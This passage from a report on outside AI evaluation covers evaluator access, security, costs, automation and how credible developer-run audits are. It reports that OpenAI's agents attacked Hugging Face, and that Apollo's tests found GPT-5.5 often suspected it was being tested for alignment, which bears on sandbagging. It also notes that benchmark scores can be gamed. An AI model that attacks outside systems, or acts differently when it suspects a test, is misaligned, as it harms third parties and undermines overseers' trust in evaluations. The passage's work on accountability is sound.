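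A model with its safeguards turned off can do real damage, and an evaluator that can't contain it shouldn't have it. But OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so moving tests back to the developer would not make them safe. A fair rule would require the same precautions from a developer's staff as from an outside evaluator.

Stricter security could still change who does the work. A large government institute can more easily afford well-isolated computers and round-the-clock monitoring than a small nonprofit can. An evaluator could avoid much of that cost by working on the developer's premises with the developer's equipment, but would then depend on the developer even more.

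Anthropic's promise of employee-like access addressed part of this problem. Dario Amodei said evaluators could publish their key findings without editorial control, including what access they "received or didn't receive" (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). They could then at least tell the public if Anthropic used security as an excuse to limit access. However, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Huamani and Chan that such arrangements would remain "company-controlled" until the companies settled their commitments and made them public.

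Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 show why access matters, because an evaluator who saw only the model's answers would have reported a much more reassuring result. Apollo told the model that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggested that it was not underperforming on purpose. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these cases it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found no such signs in comparison cases without the threat.

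### What automation changes

AI is making some outside work cheaper, which weakens the argument that an outsider saves money by building a test once for several developers. In the earlier example, a test cost 10 to build and 1 to run, so one outsider serving five developers saved 40. If AI cuts the building cost to 1, five developers that each make their own test pay 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 in total, while the outsider pays 1 + (5 × 1) = 6, so the saving falls to 4. Developers would then have little financial reason to share a test, though they might still want an outsider to make the result believable.

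Automation could also make public tests less informative. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve results on several public safety benchmarks at once, and their best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvements also generalized, which is encouraging for safety. But a developer could use the same approach to raise its scores on any test it can see, including Petri's published seeds. Some of that improvement might apply only to the test, and an outsider with private tests could help determine how much.

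AI is less dependable when the work takes judgment, which an auditor needs to decide whether an experiment supports a developer's claim. Models have designed evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful, and the AI agents that helped analyze the Hugging Face incident were often unreliable. For now, cheap automated tests are likely to give human auditors more to interpret, not replace them. A lack of skilled people, access to private evidence and readers' trust will then limit outside work more than the cost of running tests.

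### Which work could a developer do credibly?

Comparing public models is the easiest of the four kinds of work for a developer to take over. Anthropic has already done it with Petri. Other people can rerun the tests, so a developer that published a misleading ranking would risk embarrassment. Comparing unreleased models or internal practices is much harder, because a company would have to open its records to a competitor. METR could examine four companies in the same month partly because it was not competing with any of them.

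A developer could also keep a credible record of its commitments, up to a point. It could publish every version of its safety framework, list the changes and link each promise to evidence that it was kept. Outsiders could check much of this against public documents. But a company has little reason to publicize its broken promises, and it will usually interpret unclear ones in its own favor. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about the meaning of one such clause in their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A rival could track the commitments instead, but people would suspect it of trying to win customers.

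Giving governments technical advice is harder for developers to do credibly. Governments should consult developers, who know the most about their own models. But when a government asks which tests should determine whether a model is too dangerous to release, a developer's answer affects its own products, and officials often lack the staff to check it. Governments can still use developers' tools, as Britain does with Petri, if their own staff or contractors choose the tests and interpret the results.

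Audits of private evidence are the hardest for a developer to do credibly, because readers can't rerun them. An internal Anthropic team whose job includes challenging the company's safety arguments reviewed the 2025 report on sabotage risk. Anthropic still asked METR for a separate review, as a pilot of what Anthropic called "a potential future accountability process". A better internal team would find more mistakes, but outside readers still couldn't tell whether the team had reported them all.
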